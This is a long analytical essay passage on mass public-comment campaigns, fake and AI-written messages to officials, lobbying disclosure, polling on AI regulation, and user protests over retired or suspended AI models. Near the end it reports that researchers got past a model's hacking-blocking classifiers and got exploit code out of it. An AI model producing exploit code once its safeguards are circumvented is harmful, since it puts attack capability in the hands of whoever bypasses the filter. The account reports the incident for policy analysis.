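Two years later President Trump made Ajit Pai, a Republican commissioner who had voted against those rules, chairman. Pai proposed to repeal the rules. Oliver appealed to viewers again, and activists organized another day of protest, this time with Google and Facebook taking part. More than 22 million comments arrived, over five times as many as in 2014. In December 2017 the commission voted 3 to 2 for repeal.

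Party control explains most of the difference. In both years, the three commissioners from the president's party outvoted the two from the other party. The first campaign pushed a Democratic chairman towards a policy that a Democratic president had promised, while the second asked Republicans to keep rules they had opposed from the start. Messages from users probably gave Obama and Wheeler a reason to go further, but no one can say how far Wheeler would have gone without them.

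The FCC's legal duties also made it easier for Pai to go ahead. A legislator can vote against a bill simply because constituents dislike it, but an agency has to give reasons that fit the law and respond to significant arguments. Marcum and Paine (2026), two former federal officials who had to read and answer public comments, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, doesn't require agencies to consider the volume of comments.

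This leaves an agency free to cite a large comment total only when the total supports its decision. Wheeler pointed to the nearly 4 million comments when the FCC adopted the 2015 rules. In the repeal order, the FCC said it had not relied on comments without substance. Yet form letters had also been common in 2014. The Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, estimated that they made up at least 60% of the about 800,000 early comments it analyzed.

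Ignoring the form letters of 2017 would not have helped Pai's case for repeal. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Stanford researcher Ryan Singel found that 99.7% of a sample of the unique comments opposed repeal. People who write their own comments tend to care more than average, so this doesn't measure public opinion, but it does show which side had the more committed supporters.

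The dispute continued after the repeal. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and in 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but would not let the FCC forbid all such state laws. Under President Biden, the FCC restored the national rules in April 2024, again by 3 votes to 2. In January 2025 another appeals court struck them down, though California's law survived. The court held that the FCC had no authority under the statute to treat broadband like a telephone service. More public comments could not have changed that ruling, because it depended on what the statute meant.

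### Who faked the comments

In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments to the FCC were fake. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) breaks down the fake comments by side.

| Position | Fake comments | Who was behind them | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| For repeal | 8.5 million | Firms working for an industry-funded campaign | Real people, without their consent |
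| Against repeal | 7.7 million | One 19-year-old college student | Invented |
| Against repeal | 1.6 million | Unknown | Invented |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the main trade associations, paid for it. The campaign used "lead generators", marketing firms that collect people's details by offering rewards. The firms were supposed to offer people gift cards, discounted children's films or free trials of "male enhancement" products and ask them to join the campaign. Instead, they made up the responses, using names and addresses they already had. One firm used information from a data breach, Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021).

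Some comments were submitted in the names of dead people. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* describes one in the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New Yorker who had died seven years earlier. One person was disgusted that someone had used their dead father's name. The student on the other side used software to submit comments under made-up names, which inflated the count but did not attribute opinions to real people.

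James found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew about the fraud, so she did not accuse them of breaking New York law. But she reported that campaign organizers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's involvement. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in total and change their practices. They had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns. The same industry effort also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

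The fake comments probably did not change the FCC's decision. Fake comments in favour of net neutrality outnumbered those against it by about 800,000, but the FCC still repealed the rules. Pai had opposed the rules for years before the comments arrived. About 4 million comments were not identified as fake, close to the total for 2014.

The industry seems to have wanted the comments mainly as a justification. According to the attorney general's report, the broadband group thought public support would give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. An executive and former FCC chair wrote that Pai should be able to talk about the large number of comments on his side. A company can benefit from mass messages without changing an official's mind, because an official who already agrees can cite them to everyone else.

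Fake messages did more harm to the people who wrote in sincerely, because anyone who wanted to dismiss the 2017 response could point to fraud on both sides. A company that mobilizes real users faces the same suspicion, particularly if it can't show who they are.

### What AI changes

The 2017 fakes were fairly easy to spot because so many shared the same text. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators would notice if a machine wrote each letter separately. They ran the experiment in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's.

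In an experiment the researchers described in an article for Brookings, students wrote letters from the left and the right on six issues: guns, abortion and reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave these letters to GPT-3 as examples and had it write new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, roughly five each, some written by students and some by GPT-3, and counted the replies.

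Legislators replied to letters written by GPT-3 at a rate only 2 percentage points lower than to letters written by people. The rates were almost the same on guns and health care. On education, GPT-3's letters had a slightly higher reply rate, though the difference could be due to chance. On the other three issues, their reply rate was about 4 points lower. GPT-3 also made mistakes that a current model would be much less likely to make, such as introducing "Rebecca Johnson" as a single father.

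A reply doesn't show that a letter changed a legislator's vote, or even that the office believed it. The experiment also didn't test what happens when an office receives thousands of such letters. But it showed that even in 2020, legislators' offices usually couldn't filter out machine-written mail by reading it.

A letter is fake if the person named as its sender never agreed to it, whether a human or a machine wrote it. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint, reads it and sends it is expressing a real opinion, perhaps more accurately than someone who signs a petition. Software that detects AI text would flag that user's letter but miss a fake one typed by hand, so officials would do better to check that the sender exists and agreed to the letter.

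A recent dispute in Southern California shows how difficult that is. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, considered rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The agency usually gets fewer than ten comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

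Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertised itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. He would not say who paid for the campaign.

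The headline of Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* goes further than the evidence, both on whether the comments were fake and on whether they sank the rules. CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign, according to the article. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three knew nothing about them. These replies establish that some comments were fake, but they are far too few to estimate how many.

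It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but a consultant has an incentive to make that claim. Agency insiders also thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. However, nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had switched their votes, so even a small influence could have mattered.

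Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that were submitted in their names through another platform, Speak4, to oppose air-quality rules. Two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails in favour of a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes a wider pattern of apparently fake messages against renewable energy. It is often uncertain whether AI wrote any of these messages, and the 2017 campaign shows that people's names can be stolen without it.

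Local boards are probably easier to influence with mass messages than Congress or the FCC. They receive few comments, so a few thousand stand out, and they rarely have the staff or software to check where messages come from.

### How agencies are responding

Federal agencies also receive more comments than they used to. Marcum and Paine calculate that regulations.gov, the website most agencies use, published about 279,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few controversial proposals account for much of the growth. The growth began well before people had chatbots, so AI can't be the main cause.

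Until recently, anyone could inflate the comment totals on Regulations.gov. A person who attached a file could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its count. In a test described in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) raised one total from 310 to over a million. News reports had cited 500,000 comments on proposed rules for federal grants when the real figure was about 164,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question about how many people a file represented in September 2026.

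In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies should process comments. The South Coast agency has considered a secure portal for submissions. After the net neutrality investigation, New York's attorney general recommended that agencies block unauthorized bulk submissions and that advocacy groups confirm that people have agreed to comments submitted in their names. Those steps would do more to prevent impersonation than any attempt to detect machine-written prose, though strict identity checks could discourage people nervous about giving their details to the government.

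Some agencies now use AI when writing rules, and *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports worries that this could make their decisions harder to explain. An agency that used software to summarize comments would also need to make sure it didn't miss an unusual but important argument among the form letters.

### What companies have to disclose

Officials could judge a campaign more easily if they knew who had organized it, but lobbying laws often don't require companies to disclose this. The main US federal lobbying law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, covers contacts between paid lobbyists and officials. A company that asks its users to call Congress doesn't have to report the campaign, the number of people it reached or the text it gave them. Some companies calculate their lobbying expenses by a tax-law method that includes appeals to the public,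 but they report only a total. In 2007 the Senate voted to drop a proposal that would have made paid grassroots firms disclose their work.

Many states go further. New York treats urging the public to contact officials as a form of lobbying, and Washington State requires sponsors of large public campaigns to register and report their spending. But these laws usually apply only above a certain amount of spending, so they are more likely to cover television advertising than app messages, which Uber could send to every rider in a state for almost nothing. Laws that also applied above a certain number of recipients would cover more of these campaigns. Separate campaign-finance laws cover ballot measures, which is why the public knows how much Uber and its allies spent on Proposition 22.

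A 2019 California law requires automated accounts to disclose that they are bots when they try to influence people about politics. It doesn't mention AI, and it does not clearly apply to a letter that software wrote and a real person sent.

Canada's federal Lobbying Act addresses user mobilization more directly. Companies that register their lobbying must say if they use "grass-roots communication", which the law defines as appeals urging members of the public to pressure officials. They don't have to report what it cost or how many people responded. An official could therefore learn that a company uses the tactic, but not whether it prompted a particular batch of emails.

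The European Union's Transparency Register also covers grassroots initiatives and communication campaigns. Registered companies list the policies they try to influence and estimate their yearly lobbying costs, but they don't break those costs down by campaign. A regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, may reveal more. It requires labels that identify the sponsor, and its definition of political advertising includes messages a company produces in-house to influence legislation. That could cover banners like the ones YouTube showed its users in 2018, though it is unclear how regulators will treat an appeal inside a company's own product.

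Disclosure laws burden people they are not aimed at. *Mowing Down the Grassroots* (2015), from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, argues that state rules deter ordinary citizens from organizing. It calculates that a reader would need 34 years of formal education to understand the first paragraph of Massachusetts' lobbying law. In earlier research, people who tried to fill in similar disclosure forms completed only about 40% of the tasks correctly. A company with a legal department could manage such forms easily, so a law meant to expose corporate campaigns could end up mainly burdening their volunteer opponents.

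## Do AI users share the developers' interest in weaker safety rules?

Even a campaign whose messages all come from real people can surprise the company behind it, because those people have their own views. If people who rely on an AI assistant see safety laws as a threat to it, politicians have reason to fear them, and a developer that asks them to write is conveying an opinion they already hold. If they want both the assistant and the safety laws, they are more like Uber's riders, who wanted the service legalized but also wanted its drivers vetted.

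Not all developers want weaker rules. OpenAI, for example, says it supported the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. But most rules burden developers in some way, and users' reactions depend largely on how much of that burden reaches them.

### Who pays for each kind of rule

| Kind of rule | Example | Who bears the direct cost | What users notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois law | The developer | Nothing |
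| Notices and crisis protocols | SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots | Mostly the developer | A reminder, or a referral to a helpline |
| Limits on content or uses | SB 243's limits on sexual material for minors | The developer and the users affected | Refusals |
| Age checks | The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress | The developer and every user, including adults | A request for ID or a face scan |
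| Licensing, deployment limits, withdrawal | The EU's power to have a model withdrawn | The developer and everyone who uses the model | A product that arrives late or disappears |

Frontier safety laws mostly belong in the first row. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue can probably pay for an audit without raising its prices. Safety testing might delay a new model, but people seldom miss a product they haven't used yet.

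A developer's response to a rule can also make users notice it when they otherwise wouldn't. A law that lets families sue over harmful conversations doesn't require a chatbot to be cold, but a cautious company might train it to refuse more requests or might retire a popular model. Users would see the change without knowing how much of it the law required.

### What AI users tell pollsters

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and frequent users want it nearly as much as everyone else. Three polls from 2026 report frequent users' answers separately. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an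 October survey of 2,980 adults by the University of Southern California (USC). The third poll, also from October, is *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive group that advises politicians and campaigners on their messages.

| Poll | Answer | Everyone | Most frequent users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
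| Annenberg, June–July | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 63% | 71% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October | The government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% | 73% | 76% |
| Navigator Research, October | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 62% | Not reported |

Annenberg's frequent users had used AI "many times" or almost every day in the past month, while the USC figure is for daily users. The gap between users and non-users is only three points in the USC survey and eight in Annenberg's. Even the eight-point gap could be due to chance, because Annenberg's sample included only 253 non-users.

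Frequent users like AI more than non-users do. In the Annenberg poll, 29% of frequent users expected it to be good for the country, compared with 9% of non-users. But only 6% of frequent users said the government had done too much to regulate it, about half the share among non-users. Navigator found that even among people who said they loved AI, 57% wanted more regulation.

Pollsters with different politics get similar totals. Rasmussen Reports, a firm whose polls conservatives often cite, found in September that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). In YouGov's *AI poll results* (2026), a spring survey of 1,099 adult citizens, 48% said AI should be "much more regulated" and 27% said "somewhat more". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated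 Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

These questions are about regulation in general, so they don't measure how many people want developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Some respondents were probably thinking of jobs, fake videos or children. The USC survey also asked about data centres, which many people oppose for reasons unrelated to what the models can do. Navigator asked a question closer to the subject of frontier safety laws, which was to pick their two biggest concerns about AI. The most common choice, at 44%, was safety and security, a category that included cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity.

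It is also unclear how many votes depend on the issue. In October, 21% of Navigator's respondents placed AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

### How answers change when a question mentions a cost

Support for a particular bill can fall sharply when a poll question describes the bill's possible drawbacks. Supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 both commissioned polls in 2024. In one for the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test their models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, could cost start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines and might drive companies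 out of the state. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

Each question was written to get a particular answer. The Chamber's wording is probably closer to what a developer would put in an in-app message, and the responses to it suggest that a one-sided message could turn many people against a bill they know little about. In a real campaign, users would also hear from the other side.

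A milder drawback has less effect on support for safety rules. When Gallup asked Americans to choose in 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

Opponents of regulation also argue that it would help China, and President Trump has used that argument against slowing AI development. But competition with China doesn't seem to be most people's first concern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. However, the pollsters asked people to rate each goal separately, and some of those who rated both highly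 might choose competing with China if they had to pick one.

In Annenberg's spring survey, 43% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on "U.S. competition with China", and 5% expected a positive one. Frequent users gave almost the same answers. It is unclear what respondents meant by a negative effect. Some may have expected America to fall behind, which could be a reason to loosen the rules, while others may have feared a more dangerous rivalry, which could be a reason to tighten them.

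A developer might do better to attack the regulator than regulation itself. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a February survey, found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Developers would have trouble offering themselves as the alternative, because 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. When Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry, and 21% chose AI companies. A law like Illinois's, which requires a yearly outside audit, fits those preferences fairly well.

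### How much people depend on their assistants

People might change their minds about a rule if it threatened something they needed. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. That is more people than Uber or TikTok could have asked for help in the United States, but most of them live outside the country, and weekly use is only weak evidence that they depend on the product.

Daily use is a better measure. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while 38% never used it. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. But in Annenberg's surveys, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% in early spring 2026 to 16% in the summer. In both sets of surveys, most adults did not use AI daily and could lose access to it without much disruption.

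Most users in Zou's survey had already tried more than one assistant, so those who rely on AI could usually switch. Stored memories would make that harder for some. At work, the employer usually chooses the software and may have built other systems around it. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* points out that giving up ChatGPT is much less convenient than changing brands of shoes or soft drinks. These obstacles mostly delay switching, but a user who is emotionally attached to one model may not accept any other as a replacement.

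### What GPT-4o's users campaigned for

The users most attached to a model have already campaigned against its developer. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model until 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Another was stuck with a team account that no longer offered the model. Users' rights came up more often in posts that described the change as forced on users. Lai warns that the posts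 came from only 381 accounts.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. Wu sorted them with a language model, GPT-4o mini, and had not finished checking the results, so the percentages are rough. Nearly half of the posts that were clear enough to classify made a specific demand. Of those, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. Many users said that nothing could replace the model, and few posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

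None of Wu's categories covers demands to change a law, and most describe things only a developer could do. This fits the circumstances, since OpenAI had removed the model and could bring it back.

Some of these users did oppose safety measures. About a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to changes in how the model behaved, including changes made for safety. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to a different model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI had also said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, but many of the protesters valued GPT-4o for their relationship with it.

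In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) argues that such attachment can make later safety changes politically or commercially damaging. Naito analysed 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. The sample is small, and such early posts can't show what regulators would do. OpenAI's quick reversal suggests that the commercial damage was real. OpenAI said in its retirement notice (2026) that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth.

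But the protest only delayed the retirement. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. Fortune reported that about a week after the announcement, viewers of a live podcast with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent in thousands of messages about the model. The main petition had 21,900 signatures that month, according to Government Technology.

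OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users no longer had the option. 0.1% of ChatGPT's users would be several hundred thousand people, far more than the 6,270 accounts that posted under the hashtag. A small, devoted group can keep an issue in the news for months, but these users were too few and too scattered to threaten many politicians.

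### A petition against California's chatbot law

A few GPT-4o users blamed the government. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) in October, and it took effect the following January. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue. Operators have extra duties when a user is a minor, according to *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025), a summary by the law firm ZwillGen.

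Rodriguez's petition *Stop SB 243 & EU AI Act* (2026) asked lawmakers in California, Washington and the European Union to let consenting adults use "emotional AI" without the restrictions. It called the retirement of GPT-4o a direct response to legal liability. In its announcement, OpenAI instead cited improvements in newer models and low use of GPT-4o. Fear of lawsuits may also have influenced the company, but the petition's only evidence was the timing.

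The petition also complained that a chatbot had to remind every user every three hours that it was not human. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early draft describes such a rule, but the final law requires the three-hour reminders only for users the operator knows to be minors. Adults were therefore protesting partly against a rule that did not apply to them. A company that wanted to mobilize these users could easily exaggerate the law further, but would have trouble defending the exaggeration afterwards.

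At one count the petition had 629 signatures, about 3% as many as the main petition to OpenAI. In an update, Rodriguez (2026, *Governor Newsom*) urged supporters to put "serious pressure" on the governor, though Rodriguez lives in Boise, Idaho, and can't vote in California. The petition also asked OpenAI to lobby alongside its users for changes to the law, whereas in the Uber and TikTok campaigns the companies had recruited the users.

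ChatGPT's popularity seems to have made lawmakers more willing to regulate it. In a letter to colleagues published by the California State Senate (2025), Senator Stephen Padilla, who wrote SB 243, described a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. He cited OpenAI's report that more than 9 million Californians used the product every week, and argued that the bill, which later passed, should cover general-purpose chatbots as well as dedicated companions. Padilla treated those users as people the state needed to protect, although the theory of platform power predicts that so many users would make legislators nervous.

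The legislature has since considered a bill to expand SB 243's protections, including a ban on chatbots producing sexually explicit material for minors, according to an analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee. In a debate like that, adults who want fewer interruptions have to argue against bereaved parents.

### Boycotts and comments to the White House

Other users have left a developer because they thought it had too few limits. In early February 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to cancel ChatGPT, partly because Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American immigration agency, was using an OpenAI model to screen résumés. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) describes how the campaign grew after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon following the department's standoff with Anthropic.

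Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reported 700,000 pledges to cancel, and the organizers' claimed total soon passed 2.5 million. But FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* notes that the larger figure includes people who had only promised to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. If all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

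The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimates that even if 10 million users had left, OpenAI would have lost well under 1% of its revenue target for the year, because most users don't pay. By September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. The boycott did introduce Anthropic's Claude to people who had not heard of it, so the companies may have learned that some customers reward restraint.

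The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a disappointing organization by leaving it ("exit") or by complaining ("voice"). The boycotters could leave because other companies offered similar assistants, while GPT-4o's admirers complained because no other company had their model. A developer that wants users to lobby needs them to have no good substitute for its product and to complain to the government.

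The Trump administration's 2025 consultation on its AI Action Plan drew more than 10,000 responses. Many individuals objected to developers training models on artists' and writers' work without permission, which amounts to a demand for more restrictions on AI companies. However, people who answer government consultations are not typical of the public, and the White House did not ask whether they used AI, so their comments are weak evidence of what users as a group want.

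### Rules that could turn users against lawmakers

Age checks are the current proposal most likely to set users against lawmakers. Adults would notice them immediately, and if the law covered every chatbot, they could not avoid the checks by switching to another one. The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for some companies, according to *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026). Companies would have to check adults' ages too in order to keep minors out.

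Digital-rights groups are already mobilizing people against the bill. Fight for the Future leads a coalition of more than 90 organizations against online ID checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has a web page that helps visitors find their representatives and write to them. The technology trade association NetChoice makes a similar privacy argument, warning that hackers would steal the data that companies collect for age checks. On this issue the industry and many users want the same thing, and a developer could join a campaign that others had started, as Google did against SOPA.

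So far the opponents have had limited success. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 (IBTimes UK, *What Is GUARD Act?*, 2026). The original bill could have covered nearly every chatbot or AI search tool, according to EFF, but an amended version applies more narrowly to AI companions. That change spares most adults from the checks, so fewer people have a reason to write to Congress.

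Limits on what chatbots can say to adults would probably provoke a smaller but angrier opposition, much like the campaign for GPT-4o. A law that made every assistant slower or more expensive could anger many more people if they knew the law was the cause.

Reporting duties and audits are unlikely to provoke users. A developer could warn them that such rules would eventually take away their assistant, but frequent users tend to favour regulation, and the warning would be hard to believe while the product kept working.

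Removing a leading model would probably provoke users most, because they would lose something they already relied on and could see that the government had taken it. Their reaction would still depend largely on how long the model was gone and whether a rival was good enough. Users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 faced this situation when a government order made the model unavailable.

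## What happened when a government order took an AI model away

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. It stayed off for about two and a half weeks. This is the closest case to a test of whether people will defend an AI product against a government. Security experts, business customers and members of Congress objected, but there is little sign that many ordinary users did, and Anthropic does not appear to have asked them to.

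### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the model on 9 June in two versions. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of vetted organizations because, by Anthropic's account, it could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Fable 5, the version for the general public, was the same model with stronger safeguards. The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to ask for help with hacking.

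Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter, Fortune (2026) reported. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

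Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both versions down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version, and threatening criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

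The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had disabled both versions for all customers by about 10 p.m. Its older models kept working. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

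Culpepper and Thelen's theory implies that politicians would hesitate to take away a popular assistant, but the Trump administration took Fable away about a day after Jassy's call. However, Fable had been public for only three days, so officials may have thought few people would miss it.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the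 same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but at least one outsider who read Amazon's report agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would ask.

The government did not publish its evidence. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials also distrusted Anthropic for other reasons. They had considered export controls a few weeks earlier, after the company gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications firm that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic then withdrew the firm's access. Proof that other models could find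 the same flaws would not have shown officials whether they could rely on the company.

### Who protested

The best-organized protest came from cybersecurity professionals. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, led an open letter that had over 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). It had more than 100 by Monday, according to Ortutay's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (2026), and nearly 150 by Tuesday. The signatories included staff of Adobe, Zoom, Nvidia and Google. They argued that the order took a good tool away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind, and they asked for an open, scientific way to assess AI risks.

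The public protest was much smaller. A Change.org petition, *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5*, started on 13 June and seems to have had 49 signatures at one count, about a third as many as the experts' letter. The main petition to save GPT-4o had 21,900. Some users probably complained elsewhere, and other petitions may have circulated, but nothing suggests a movement like #keep4o.

The petition closely followed Anthropic's statement. It repeated the company's description of the jailbreak, its comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its call for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical fact". Anthropic had not asked anyone to repeat these points, and the petition's author may simply have found them convincing.

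The low number of signatures has ordinary explanations. Fable's users had three days to get attached to it, while GPT-4o's had 15 months before OpenAI first removed it. Fable's users could also go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which many had probably been using the week before, or try a rival. Anthropic had told them it was working to restore access as soon as possible. The company said Fable was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but most of them must have had access to it without having come to need it.

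Businesses had more at stake. Anthropic reportedly had over 300,000 business customers (Fortune, 2026), and some had already built the new model into their work. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, so it would have been in trouble even if Anthropic had been able to keep Fable running for Americans. Legion called the harm to its business "existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

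Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked what legal powers and technical tests he had relied on, how Anthropic could get the models back, and whether other developers should expect the same treatment. They wanted an answer by 26 June. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office, mentions users only in a list of affected groups, along with developers, researchers and investors.

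Other members were cautious. Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, told CyberScoop he was "a little skeptical" because the administration had already shown its dislike of Anthropic. Republican Senator Mike Rounds said he would withhold judgment until he was briefed. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, thought the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a security issue but worried about defenders losing their tools (CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*). None of them described calls or letters from constituents.

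Like Uber's riders, these critics wanted the product back, and few of them opposed regulation. Anthropic's statement said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a proper law, and the petition accepted that too. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, told Bloomberg Government that Mythos didn't need restricting yet but that a later model might (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026)).

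### Whether Anthropic mobilized its users

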